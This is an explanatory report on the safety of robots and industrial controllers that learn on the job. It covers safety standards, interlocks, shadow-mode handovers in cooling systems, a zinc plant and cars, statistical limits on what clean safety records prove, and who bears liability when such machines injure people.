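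The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 sets out how reliable each safety function should be. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by a member of the standards committee, gives examples:

| Safety function | What it does | Default reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Ends all hazardous machine functions | Level c |
| Protective stop | Ends the hazards that a gate or sensor guards against | Level d |
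| Enabling function | Triggers a protective stop when the person lets go or clenches | Level d |
| Reduced speed | Keeps speed at or below 250 mm/s | Level d |

The levels run from a to e, with e the most reliable. The 2011 edition required level d for almost every function. The new edition gives each function its own default level, which designers can depart from if they carry out a fuller risk assessment. The new edition also divides robots into two classes and sets lower requirements for very weak ones that pose no significant hazard. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that the part of the standard for robot makers went from a few required safety functions to more than 20. Since September 2026, designers who follow the new edition have been able to presume that they meet the EU safety requirements it covers, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision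 (EU) 2026/2015* (2026).

Level d allows a dangerous failure only once every 1 million to 10 million hours, according to heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. At the worse end of that range, if a fault stayed hidden until a yearly test, the safety function would be out of action about 0.4% of the time. The earlier calculation for the packing line assumed that an interlock misses 1% of hazardous moves. If a real interlock missed that many, most of the misses would come from hazards it was not equipped to detect, and better electronics would not help with those.

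Chemical plants keep control and protection separate. An ordinary controller holds a reactor near its target temperature, say 150 °C. A second system, called a safety instrumented system, has its own temperature sensor, logic and valve. If the temperature passes 180 °C, this system trips the process, for example by shutting off the feed while the cooling keeps running. A learned controller can adjust the heating freely below that limit, but it should not be able to change the limit or hold the valve open. A trip protects the operators and the plant's neighbors, but the owner loses the batch and perhaps a day's production.

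### Harm that interlocks don't prevent

Injuries can happen even when every safeguard works as intended. An arm moving at 250 millimeters a second can still trap a finger against a fixture. For robots that are allowed to touch people, the standard therefore limits both force and pressure, and distinguishes a body part that the robot pushes aside from one that it clamps. The pressure limit is important for learning robots because a policy that learned to carry a screwdriver bit with the point facing outward would raise the pressure of a collision without exceeding any force limit. A push of 20 newtons through a pad of one square centimeter is harmless to most people, but the same push through a tool tip of one square millimeter produces 100 times the pressure. OSHA also warns that even a robot that lifts only 3 kilograms can be very dangerous in some applications.

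Safeguards for people don't protect products. A gate switch won't stop an arm from crushing boxes while the gate is closed. A force that a hand can tolerate may crack a circuit board, so owners who want to protect their goods have to set lower force limits. Stopping can also cause damage, for instance if the gripper drops its load. The 2025 standard adds a "normal stop", which should bring the robot to rest without releasing the load, partly to discourage people from using the emergency stop for routine work.

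People also get around safeguards. A former safety director at General Motors told the Association for Advancing Automation about an injury at a car-parts supplier near Detroit. A maintenance worker had spent 40 minutes disabling the interlock on a robot cell. When an operator went in, the robot was still on and started moving, though it didn't seriously injure her. The plant's managers insisted that nobody should ever defeat an interlock. But the work was impossible with the interlock as designed, because opening the gate cut all the power to the cell and the operator had to set a gauge inside that needed power.

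DGUV found a milder form of this in its tests of detection zones. Cautious people kept extra distance from the boundary, but others looked for the shortest route and accepted setting off the sensor if it didn't slow production much. DGUV recommends shaping the zone closely around the hazard so that people have less reason to bypass it. After the gate-bypass death in Michigan, NIOSH's *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984) recommended backing up gate switches with motion sensors, light curtains or floor sensors. It also advised that whenever somebody had to work within the robot's reach, a second person should be present who could switch it off.

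Online training gives people a strong reason to bypass a gate. If opening it, resetting the scene and restarting the robot added 20 seconds to each attempt, 500 attempts would take almost three hours longer. A developer who fits an ordinary gate to a training cell probably can't rely on people to use it every time.

### Robots that fall when the power goes off

Stopping a robot arm that is bolted to the floor is usually the safe thing to do. But a robot balancing on two legs needs power to stay upright, so an emergency stop that cuts the power can make it fall on the person who pressed the button. If it is carrying a box one meter above the floor, the box lands in less than half a second.

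Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company changed the safety system of its humanoid robot, Digit. The first safety controller sat outside the robot, and Digit fell if the two lost contact. Agility then put a separate safety controller inside Digit, which can step in if the main computer makes a bad decision, and added a stop that brings the robot to rest before the power goes off. These changes were still not enough to guarantee the safety of people nearby, so Agility kept every Digit at a customer's site behind physical barriers.

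In September 2026 Agility unveiled Digit 5, a humanoid robot designed to work near people. It detects people with sensors and AI and can stop or sit down to avoid a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Lights or sounds warn people when it is about to move. Sitting down is sensible for a machine that can't safely switch off while standing. But the new model can also carry up to about 50 pounds instead of 35, which makes a fall or a dropped load more dangerous.

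Agility says its robots have worked more than 65,000 hours for customers. Earlier models worked those hours behind barriers, so the record is poor evidence of how often Digit 5 will fail to notice a person. The person detector is also a learned program. Agility can keep it separate from the policy that moves the robot and leave it unchanged while that policy trains, but can't test it as completely as a gate switch. Agility's response is to measure how often its AI fails, tell customers about the remaining risk, and monitor robots in use in case performance declines. It is also helping to write a technical specification on using AI in safety functions.

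Robots like Digit have no finished international safety standard. The existing standards don't fit them, according to a proposal to ISO, the international standards body. ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot that moves around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing machines, and the one for service robots doesn't cover industrial workplaces. ISO has since drafted a new standard, ISO 25785-1, which a committee was still reviewing in mid-2026. The draft covers robots with legs or wheels that could become unstable without power, but only in workplaces that keep the public out, so it would not apply to a humanoid learning to fold laundry in a family's home.

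Sensor distances are also harder to set for a robot that walks, because the area it can reach moves with it and a fixed line on the floor soon becomes wrong. BSI's *BS EN ISO 13855:2024* (2024) lists, among the changes to the distance standard, a way to calculate a varying separation distance for mobile machines when the direction people will approach from is unknown.

### How to accept a machine that keeps changing

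An acceptance test shows that a particular machine, with particular settings, behaved acceptably on the day of the test. For a conventional robot, the result stays valid because the program stays the same until someone edits it. OSHA calls a robot's movements predictable as long as the workpiece and the surroundings don't change. A robot in training may move differently after every update, even when both stay the same. Engineers have three ways to deal with this, and each works in different circumstances.

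**Freezing and re-testing.** The developer stops the training, fixes the policy and tests that version before anyone uses it. This option is the closest to existing practice, and a checksum of the policy file can prove that the robot is running the version that passed. But the testing takes far too long to repeat for every update. If an owner wants to be 95% confident that a version makes fewer than one hazardous movement per 1,000 attempts, the robot has to complete about 3,000 attempts without one, by the rule of thumb used earlier for injury rates. Gu and colleagues' attempts with the screwdriver bit lasted about 32 seconds each, so 3,000 would take almost 27 hours. Their session produced roughly eight versions in under an hour, and testing them all would take nearly nine days of continuous running. The target is also lenient, because it could allow about one hazardous movement every nine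 hours of running.

Re-testing is much more practical at the end of a day or a week. The developer also loses surprisingly little by waiting. When Gu and colleagues kept the policy fixed while collecting data and trained only afterwards, the final policies were about as good.

One method is to put fixed limits around the changing policy. The integrator accepts the cell on the assumption that the policy might command anything. Technicians send the worst commands they can think of, such as full speed toward the fence with the heaviest load, and check that the safety controller limits or stops each one. If it does, the result applies to every later version of the policy, because no version can bypass the controller. Of the three methods, only this one protects people while the policy is changing.

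The limits have to be tight enough for the worst possible policy, so they also slow down a good one. They don't check whether the robot packs boxes properly, and they don't prevent any of the harm that can happen within them, including harm from the outward-facing screwdriver bit.

**Formal change control** forbids anyone to alter the machine without a written procedure that sets out who assesses and approves the change, which tests to repeat and how to restore the old version. US rules for plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals require such a procedure, except when a part is replaced with an equivalent one. A new version of a policy is not an equivalent part, even if it has the same size and does the same job, because a policy that has mastered its task can still become much less safe after further training, as the Pong program did.

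A workable procedure for the packing line might let the developer publish new software versions for the same task during supervised sessions, as long as the safety settings stay the same. A different gripper, a heavier product or a wider working area would require a new risk assessment and a new stopping test. Any change to the safety settings would mean repeating the site acceptance test. The employer would need advance notice of updates and the power to veto them.

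These methods can cover different stages of the same project. Fixed limits can protect people during a training session by restricting how hard the robot can hit them, but a robot with only these limits may still hit people regularly. Developers can use re-testing to decide which version goes into normal use, and change control to notice when the limits no longer fit the job.

### Who pays for each safeguard

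Most safeguards reduce somebody's chance of injury by making somebody else lose time or money.

| Safeguard | Who gains protection | Who pays, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Fence with an interlocked gate | Workers and passers-by | Owner, in floor space and stopped production |
| Speed limit of 250 mm/s | The person in the cell | Developer and owner, in longer sessions |
| Person-detecting sensor | Anyone who walks up to the robot | Owner, in a stop whenever someone comes too close |
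| Force and pressure limits | Anyone the robot touches | Owner, in lighter loads and slower work |
| Re-testing a frozen policy | People who work near it later | Developer, in delay; owner, in robot time; testers, in some extra risk |
| Sitting down instead of cutting power | People near a balancing robot | Developer, in engineering; owner, in the price |

Safety stops can take up enough time to influence behavior. If a sensor stops the packing robot 30 times in an eight-hour shift for 40 seconds each time, the owner loses 20 minutes, or about 4% of the shift. A worker on piece rates further down the line also loses some of that time. Disabling the sensor would give the owner those 20 minutes back, but whoever next walked into the arm would bear the harm. That person may not know the sensor is off, like the operator near Detroit who walked into a cell after a colleague had disabled its interlock.

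The owner helps pay for all six safeguards in the table, the developer for only three. When a machine is trained on the owner's premises, the developer gets the data and the owner bears the loss from the stopped line, unless their contract divides it. Charging the developer for stoppages would give it a reason to design safeguards that interrupt work less, but also to ask for looser limits, so the employer should keep control of the safety settings whoever pays.

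Agility and its customers have a strong financial incentive to move away from barriers. Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, said that a warehouse can't surround each of 150 robots with a 10-by-20 set of plexiglass walls. If he meant feet, the enclosures would take up 30,000 square feet. Removing them frees that space for the owner and makes the robots more useful, which helps Agility sell them. Workers who share the floor lose the protection of a wall and have to rely on the robots to detect them every time.

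## Shadow mode and staged handover in plants and vehicles

Fences and safety controllers restrict what a machine can do to the people around it, whatever its policy commands. An owner can also restrict which of the policy's decisions the machine carries out. At first it carries out none, then only those a person approves, then any within a narrow range, and finally all of them. Each step gives the policy feedback it could not get before and exposes more equipment or people to its mistakes.

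### Four stages of handover

| Stage | What the person does | What feedback the policy gets | Who is exposed to its mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Runs the machine as usual, or leaves it to the old controller; reviews differences later | What the person or old controller did, and what followed | Nobody physically, though the sensors may record passers-by |
| Advisory mode | Accepts, changes or rejects each recommendation | The person's decision, and the results of accepted advice | Anyone an approved action could harm; the operator has more work |
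| Limited control | Sets the permitted range, watches, and takes control back if necessary | The results of its own actions within that range | The owner, and anyone within reach |
| Full control | Watches for problems and approves new versions | The results of its own actions in all normal conditions | The same people, for more hours and in rarer situations |

Advisory mode suits slow processes, such as a cooling system that needs a decision every five minutes, because an operator has time to read each recommendation. A car at 45 mph covers 10 meters in half a second, so nobody could approve each steering movement. Carmakers therefore tend to go straight from recording to a policy that drives while a person supervises.

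*LC-Opt* (2025), which provides a simulated cooling system for testing data-center controllers, puts training in the simulation and a test with real hardware before shadow mode. It describes shadow mode as a way to check performance on live data "without any risk". That is true of physical harm while shadow mode lasts, but risk arises afterwards if the owner hands over control based on results that shadow mode can't provide.

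### Google's data centers

In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for cooling Google's data centers. Operators checked the recommendations and carried them out themselves. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that the operators learned some better practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment. But following the recommendations took too much effort, and the operators asked whether Google could get the same savings without that effort.

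The complaint is plausible, because the later system chose new settings every five minutes and an operator would have had to judge 96 sets of recommendations in an eight-hour shift. But this is a company's account of its own product, and Gamble and Gao don't report how many recommendations the operators rejected. That number would help show how much protection Google gave up when it stopped asking for approval, since an operator who approves everything provides little. Rejecting every surprising recommendation also has a drawback, because the policy can't learn what those recommendations would have done.

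In the 2018 version, the software controls the cooling directly. It predicts the energy use and temperatures that different settings would produce, then discards settings whose predicted effects are too uncertain or that would break the operators' limits. The data center's own controller checks the chosen settings against a second set of limits before applying them. Operators can switch off AI control at any time, and the plant then returns smoothly to its old rules. If the software breaks a safety constraint, the system automatically falls back to a neutral state.

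Google kept the software within a narrow operating range, which gave up some of the savings. The improvement in cooling efficiency still grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. These figures are relative to the data centers' past performance, so other changes during those months may explain part of the gain. Google's earlier figure for the recommendation system, a 40% cut in cooling energy, drew criticism for lacking peer review and reproducibility, according to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) doesn't count the Google system as confirmed reinforcement learning and relies instead on later trials in two commercial buildings.

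### Two buildings on alternate days

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, ran these trials at a university campus and at a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Both sites cooled their air with chilled water from a central plant, which ran on fixed rules from the building-controls company Trane. For three months at each site, the learned policy and the fixed rules alternated daily. The team compared hours with similar weather and demand, and left out the two hours after each change of controller. The policy used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. This is much stronger evidence than a comparison with past energy use, because the old rules were running during the same months.

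The handover was easy to reverse. The fixed rules ran the plant by default, and the policy took over only when an operator flipped a switch. Control went back to the rules automatically if the policy broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or could not find any permitted action. DeepMind or Trane could also stop the policy by hand, but only Trane could switch it on again after a manual stop.

Within those limits, the policy learned from its own actions, and the team retrained it every day. In 5% of its decisions, it tried settings that looked promising but whose results were uncertain. It made a decision every five minutes, so it ran about 14 of these experiments per day of AI control. The software could enforce 59 limits on the settings themselves, such as keeping each chiller's target temperature between 40 and 52 °F. It could only predict whether later sensor readings would stay within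 another 24 limits, so it left a larger margin when its predictions were less certain. The plant stayed within those 24 limits most of the time, about as often as under the fixed rules.

A bad experiment would probably have wasted some electricity or left rooms too warm for a while. The people in those rooms, including patients at the clinic, could not switch off the experiment themselves.

### A zinc plant, one control at a time

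Dugald River is a zinc mine in Queensland, Australia. Its plant separates the zinc by flotation, in which air bubbles rise through a mixture of ground ore, water and chemicals and carry the zinc minerals into a froth. In January 2025 the mine let software based on neural networks choose 16 settings for part of this process, including air flow, froth depth and chemical doses. Smith, Malcolm and colleagues (2026) describe the handover in detail in *Commissioning a Process Twin for Setpoint Decision Automation at Dugald River Mine*. They work for the mine's owner, MMG, or for Hatch, an engineering firm that helped build the system, so the account is not independent.

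The engineers first gave the software artificial disturbances and situations from the plant's past. In the "soak test" that followed, the software ran on site but did not influence production. This was effectively shadow mode, and the team used it to look for logic errors and to compare the model's predictions with the plant's output. During the handover, operators switched on one kind of control at a time. The software was setting all the air flows and doses of the main chemical within three hours, and everything by the third day. For four days and nights, the team watched the results and loosened the limits step by step. An operator could keep some of the 16 settings and leave the rest to the software. If the model's errors passed a threshold, control returned to the operator.

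When the team loosened the limits and let the chemical dose approach the edge of the training data, the plant's actual zinc recovery drifted away from the software's target. The soak test could not have shown this, because the software's doses never reached the ore.

The software still had problems after it passed a four-day acceptance test. It ran the process for more than 90% of the available time in the first two months, but only 75% over the year to date. One interruption followed model errors and a drop in product quality, and another followed the failure of an instrument that measures particle size. The team now typically retrains the model every six to eight weeks.

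To measure the benefit, the mine switched the software on and off in random order, in blocks of at least eight shifts. After 175 shifts, with the trial still running, the software had raised zinc recovery by 0.53 percentage points, a statistically significant gain. Recovery was already 97.1% in 2024, so the software saved nearly a fifth of the zinc that this part of the plant was still losing. An earlier study based on past data had predicted a gain of 0.8 points, but for a version that aimed only at recovery rather than overall revenue. The owner bears most of the risk, since bad settings lose zinc or lower the product's value.

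### What shadow mode cannot show

Shadow mode is good at testing predictions but much worse at testing actions. If a car's software predicts that a vehicle in the next lane will cut in, the software can check the prediction three seconds later, because the prediction has no effect on the other driver. Shadow mode can also reveal dead sensors and mismatched units.

Shadow mode doesn't show the consequences of a policy's actions, because nobody carries them out. Suppose a driving policy steers slightly too far to the right, so that the car would drift by 2 centimeters a second. In shadow mode a person keeps the car centered, and the log records only a trivial disagreement every second. If the policy were driving and never corrected itself, the car would be a meter off its line after 50 seconds. Like a recording, shadow mode covers only the situations that arise when a person is in charge.

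The building trials show that records from an old controller can be misleading. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues started with months of data from the fixed rules, which had kept many settings the same throughout. A model could therefore predict energy use quite accurately from the weather and the demand for cooling, without learning how the settings affected it. When the team changed the settings in the model's input, its predictions often stayed the same. The team wrote tests for this problem, such as checking whether predicted energy use changed with the number of chillers running. It eventually trained the policy only on data from AI control, although it had roughly ten times as much from the fixed rules. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds a related gap in data center research, where papers rarely connect prediction accuracy to energy savings.

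People don't react to an action the car never takes, either. A pedestrian may step back when a car edges forward, and a driver behind may brake too late when it stops suddenly. Neither happens if the car only records what it would have done. Shadow mode also doesn't test how well a person supervises the car, because that person is still driving and has a reason to watch the road. After the handover, the same person has to watch a machine drive, a task that people in the simulator did increasingly badly over 40 minutes.

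A policy isn't necessarily wrong when it disagrees with a person. In the building trials, the policy often ran the cooling towers harder than the old rules did, which used more power in the towers but saved even more in the chillers. A reviewer who scored the policy by its agreement with the rules would have marked this as an error. The team also found that the rules had sometimes chosen settings that the policy's limits did not allow. The limits were too strict, so the team relaxed them. A policy can also agree with people and still be unsafe, since one that learned from human drivers may brake too late in the same places as they do.

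Shadow mode therefore only delays exploration. For the policy to learn the effect of an action that nobody has tried, the machine eventually has to carry out that action.

Some owners may not need much exploration. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites energy savings of 14% to 21% at a working data center from a policy trained on stored data. The Dugald River software also learned from past operation, and its designers keep it within the range of its training data. Learning from past data can work if earlier operators varied the settings enough to reveal their effects. It is still unclear how widely this approach applies, since *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes learned control in full-scale data centers as being at an early stage.

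### How far preparation reduces trips

If a policy has to explore, what it has learned beforehand makes a big difference. Soesanto (2024) measured this in *Digital Twin and Smart Automation for Bitumen Extraction Process*, a master's thesis at the University of Alberta, for a vessel that separates oil sands by letting bitumen, a heavy form of oil, rise while sand sinks. Soesanto counted process trips, which occur when the level or density in the vessel goes so far out of range that the process has to stop. The plant was a detailed simulation, even during what Soesanto calls online training, so no real vessel tripped.

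| Preparation before online training | Trips in five simulated years | Trips with a fallback controller | Times the fallback took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,591 | 11 | 12,085 |
| Imitating an existing controller's behavior over time | 318 | 2 | 3,644 |
| Practice in an approximate simulator | 95 | 0 | 1,556 |

The two kinds of preparation cut trips by factors of 8 and 27. But even 95 trips in five years is 19 a year, which is a lot for a vessel that works properly only when its contents are calm. With each trip, the owner would lose production, equipment would wear, and workers would have to restart the process.

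Soesanto then added a fallback. Whenever the vessel got close to a trip, an alarm gave control to a conventional controller, which brought the vessel back to normal. The best-prepared policy then averaged zero trips, but only because the fallback stepped in about six times a week. The trip count alone doesn't show how often the policy needed the fallback. A real plant would also need an independent trip system in case both controllers failed.

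The simplest way to use shadow-mode records is to train the policy to copy the old controller's action in each situation. In Soesanto's tests, a policy trained this way worked only in conditions like those in the records, and during further training it never performed as well as one trained from scratch. The conventional controller also kept the vessel closer to its targets than any of the learned policies did, although the learned policies generally made gentler adjustments and ran up to ten times faster. An owner with a good conventional controller might reasonably decide not to hand over control to a learned policy.

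### What carmakers say about shadow mode

In 2016 Tesla planned to let its cars brake based on radar, which can mistake an overhead sign for an obstacle. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Upgrade Will Make Radar A Primary Control Sensor* (2016) reproduces Tesla's announcement, which said that the cars would at first only record such objects and "silently compare" when they would have braked with what the driver did. Fortune (2016) reported that the system would not act on radar until the data showed that false braking would be rare. This is a sensible condition for leaving shadow mode, but it doesn't cover failures to brake. If a thousand drivers pass safely under a sign, the software can learn not to brake for the sign, but those drives don't test whether it would brake for a truck parked underneath.

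Tesla confirmed in a letter to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which Automotive Testing Technology International quoted in February 2018, that customers' cars were running self-driving features in shadow mode. The company said it could draw on billions of miles of driving, although it had not tested any car in autonomous mode on California's public roads that year. People drove those miles, so a mile without a crash is no evidence that the software would have avoided one.

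Rivian also learns from its customers' cars. Its chief executive, Scaringe, quoted in Fortune (2025), said that the cars identify interesting events, which the company uses to train a large model offline before putting a smaller version back into the vehicle. Rivian planned to sell its autonomy features for a one-time price of $2,500, so the customers who supply the data could also pay for the result.

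GM moved on from manually driven data collection in March 2026, when its software began driving on public roads under supervision. Haq (2026), in *Building the driver of the future*, writes that GM simulates about 100 years of human driving every day, but that no simulation can reproduce all the complexity of real roads. Haq is the GM vice president responsible for autonomy and has an interest in presenting road tests as necessary, though the evidence from cooling and flotation supports the claim about simulation. GM's *Building the case for AV safety* (2026) describes separate safety cases (structured arguments backed by evidence) for the test fleet and the finished product. The separation is useful because the test cars have a supervisor watching the road, whereas GM intends its first "eyes-off" product, due in 2028, to work without one.

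Outsiders would learn more about each of these companies from the number of dangerous errors found in shadow mode, and the number found only after the handover, than from total mileage.

### How much a clean record proves

A policy builds up a safety record of its own only once it is in control. Suppose it fails with probability $p$ in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through $n$ trials without a failure is

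$$(1-p)^n\approx e^{-np}.$$

This probability falls to 5% when $np=\ln 20\approx3$, which gives the 95% upper bound of $3/n$ used earlier for injury rates. If a machine runs for 3,000 hours without a failure, its owner can claim only that the rate is below one in 1,000 hours. One failure raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, so the owner would need about 4,700 hours in total to make the same claim.

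Showing that a rate is below one in a million hours takes three million hours without an event, or more than three and a half years for a fleet of 96 robots running day and night. The same fleet could collect 3,000 hours in less than a day and a half. But those hours would not be fully independent, because the robots would share a policy and probably handle similar boxes. The robots also would not have worked through a hot summer or a holiday rush in that time.

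The bound also applies to only one version of the policy. The building policy changed every day, so no version could have more than 24 clean hours, enough to rule out only failure rates above one in 8 hours. A Dugald River version that lasts eight weeks could reach 1,344 hours, enough to rule out rates above one in 448 hours. Owners who add up the hours of several versions assume that no update made the policy worse, which needs separate evidence. Hours in shadow mode count only for failures that the log can reveal, such as a command outside the permitted range, and not for accidents.

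Tesla's *Article 39*, the company's evidence for European approval of its supervised driving system, reports that Tesla's test fleet covered 793,000 miles in eight European countries without a collision that the company attributed to the system. By the $3/n$ rule, the true rate of such collisions could still be as high as 3.8 per million miles. Tesla's European customers had 0.45 major collisions per million miles when they drove themselves on larger city streets with active safety features on. At that rate, a human driver would have a 70% chance of covering 793,000 miles without a major collision. The test record is therefore compatible with a system several times worse than a human driver, or a much better one. The supervisors may also have prevented collisions that the system would otherwise have caused.

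Tesla also reports more than 230,000 tests of how the system handled individual road features, such as crosswalks and roundabouts, with no safety-critical events. If the tests were independent, the upper bound on the rate of such events would be about one in 77,000 tests. But they took place on fixed routes in six cities, so many probably repeated the same crosswalks and roundabouts.

Larger samples are much more informative, even when they contain crashes. In early 2024, Tesla's North American customers drove 3.4 million miles on arterial roads with the system and had no major collisions. Tesla's upper limit for the collision rate was still 1.08 per million miles, well above the 0.59 for manual driving with active safety features. In the first ten months of 2025, there were 29 major collisions in 201 million miles, or 0.14 per million, clearly below the manual rate. Tesla acknowledges that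 it could not control for weather, traffic or time of day, so customers may have used the system on easier trips. The rates also measure the system and its driver together.

### What waiting costs

Every month in shadow mode costs the owner a month of the policy's benefits. Let $b$ be the monthly benefit, $m$ the number of months, $\Delta p$ the reduction in the chance of a serious failure, and $C$ the cost of that failure. Waiting is worthwhile if

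$$\Delta p\times C>b\times m.$$

Suppose a building spends $1 million a year on energy for its cooling plant. Saving 9% of that would be worth $7,500 a month, so waiting three months costs $22,500. If the wait lowers the chance of a serious failure by one percentage point, it is worthwhile only if the failure would cost more than $2.25 million. Losing a hall full of servers might cost that much, but letting a shopping center get warm for an afternoon would not.

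$\Delta p$ is the hardest number to estimate. Shadow mode probably reveals wrong units and broken connections within days, so later weeks add less unless they bring new conditions, such as a heat wave. It never reveals faults that depend on the policy's own actions. It makes more sense to look for those under limited control, with a narrow range and a fallback, as the operators at Dugald River did. A narrow range also gives up some of the benefit, but it lets the owner see the results of the policy's actions.

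Most of the cooling and flotation risks fall on the owner, who has good reason to weigh them properly. With a packing robot or a car, much of $C$ may fall on someone else. Suppose an injury would cost $5 million, of which the owner would pay $1 million, and the other numbers stay the same. Waiting would cost $22,500 and prevent $50,000 of expected harm, but the owner would save only $10,000 of that and would do better financially by handing over control at once. The developer also has a reason to hurry, because the data it most needs arrive only once the policy's actions reach the machine.

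## Who pays after harm, and whether those exposed agreed

When a learning robot injures someone, who pays depends less on what the robot did than on who employs the injured person. Suppose that in the United States, where the rules vary by state, a ten-minute-old version of the packing policy moves a robot arm too early and breaks two fingers of someone reaching into the box. In this invented example, treatment costs $12,000, the injured person loses $8,000 in wages by missing eight weeks of work at $200 a day, and a court would value the pain at $30,000, for a total of $50,000.

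### One accident and three injured people

If the supervisor works for the owner and breaks the fingers, workers' compensation pays. Employers buy this insurance, and the supervisor can claim on it without proving that anyone was at fault. It typically covers medical care and about two-thirds of lost wages (here, $17,333). It pays nothing for pain. In return, the supervisor loses the right to sue the owner.

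This protection has exceptions for deliberate harm. In Ohio, an employee who sues must show that the employer intended the injury, but courts presume intent if the employer deliberately removed a safety guard. An owner who disabled an interlock to save time might therefore lose the protection.

The bar on lawsuits protects only the employer, so the supervisor can still sue the developer, the integrator or the maker of the arm. The family of the car-plant worker killed in 1979 won $10 million from the robot's manufacturer. The supervisor would have to show that one of these companies was careless, or that the product was defective or lacked a proper warning. If the supervisor wins, the compensation insurer can usually recover its payments from the damages.

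If the supervisor works for the developer instead, as the driver in Tempe worked for Uber, the bar protects the company that decided how often the policy would change and that keeps the data. The supervisor could sue the owner over a missing guard, but the owner didn't train the policy. So the person who spends the most time near the arm may be unable to sue the company with the most control over its behavior. That company pays insurance premiums, which tend to rise after claims, but the insurance doesn't cover the $30,000 of pain.

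If the injured person is a cleaner who works for an outside contractor, the contractor's insurer pays the same $17,333, and the cleaner can usually sue both the owner and the developer. A packer from a staffing agency may have fewer options, because many states treat a factory that directs an agency worker's daily tasks as a second employer and protect it from lawsuits too. Two people working at the same arm could therefore have different rights because of contracts between companies.

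A visitor on a factory tour gets no workers' compensation. The visitor can sue everyone involved for the full $50,000 but has to prove fault or a defect, which may take years. If a jury finds the visitor 20% to blame for stepping over a painted line, most states would reduce the award to $40,000. If the visitor's lawyer takes a third of that, the visitor would keep about $26,700.

| Injured person | Paid without proving fault | Can't usually sue | Can sue |
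|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor employed by the owner | $17,333 | Owner | Developer, integrator, arm maker |
| Supervisor employed by the developer | $17,333 | Developer | Owner, integrator, arm maker |
| Contractor's cleaner | $17,333 | Contractor | Owner, developer, integrator, arm maker |
| Agency packer | $17,333 | Agency and, in many states, owner | Developer, integrator, arm maker |
| Visitor | Nothing | | Owner, developer, integrator, arm maker |

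A real lawsuit in Arizona resembles the cleaner's case. *Lawsuit says Arizona University Employee Struck, Hurt by Food Delivery Robot* (Carey, 2026) describes a 73-year-old Arizona State University parking attendant's encounter with a Starship delivery robot in Tempe in 2023. According to the police report, she waited for it to pass and then walked behind it. The robot reversed and knocked her onto her back, then reversed into her again while she was on the ground. She had a four-inch cut near her elbow, and later had back pain and trouble walking. Police said Starship supplied video from the robot and asked for her contact details so it could offer insurance information and "promo codes".

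She was at work, so her employer's insurance would normally cover her treatment and part of her wages. She is suing Starship for medical costs, lost wages, and pain and suffering. She alleges that the robot was defective and still being tested, and that the unnamed Starship employee monitoring it was negligent. The supervisor of a test robot can therefore also be accused in a civil case, although an employer normally has to pay for its staff's carelessness at work.

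Starship blames her own negligence, earlier injuries and a third party. In Arizona, the third-party defense can reduce what a defendant owes, because juries can assign part of the fault to someone outside the lawsuit and each defendant normally pays only its own share. If a jury in the cleaner's case put 40% of the fault on the developer and 60% on the contractor, the developer would owe $20,000. The cleaner couldn't sue the contractor for the rest because the contractor is the cleaner's employer.

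### The Benavides verdict

A Florida case against Tesla shows how a jury may divide blame between a machine's maker and an inattentive person. In April 2019 a driver using Autopilot dropped his phone and looked down for it. He was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The car went through an intersection at the end of a road and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

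In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found the driver 67% at fault and Tesla 33%. It valued the victims' losses at $129 million. Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million against the company. Tesla said it would appeal, so the victims' side may receive a different amount.

The jury held Tesla partly responsible even though it found the driver twice as much at fault, so a developer can't assume that telling a human to pay attention moves all the liability to that human. But the victims were bystanders, who were free to sue. If a safety driver employed by Tesla had suffered the same injuries, workers' compensation would probably have been the driver's only claim against the company.

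### European liability for products that keep learning

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) sets new rules on liability for defective products. It covers products first sold or put into use after 8 December 2026, and member states have to bring it into national law by 9 December that year. It replaces a 1985 directive, which will still cover products already on the market, so two identical robots delivered a week apart could come under different laws. The new directive also counts software as a product. Someone injured in 2027 by a robot sold in 2025 might therefore argue that the new rules cover its latest policy, and courts will have to decide whether they do.

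The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. In judging this, courts must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after the sale.

Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. They can't use this defense for defects in software or updates within their control, and being able to supply updates counts as control. A developer that sends the packing robot a new policy every five boxes therefore can't avoid liability by showing that the robot was safe on delivery. The defense might still work for a robot that learns only on the owner's premises, if the developer can't update it and had no part in the training.

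The owner can become liable too. The directive's definition of a manufacturer includes a company that develops a product for its own use. It also includes anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. For machinery, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) defines a substantial modification as a change that the manufacturer didn't plan or foresee and that creates a hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require new guards that affect the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong. Training that the manufacturer planned for doesn't qualify, however much it changes the arm's movements, but an owner who taught the packing robot to cut cardboard with a blade might well have substantially modified it.

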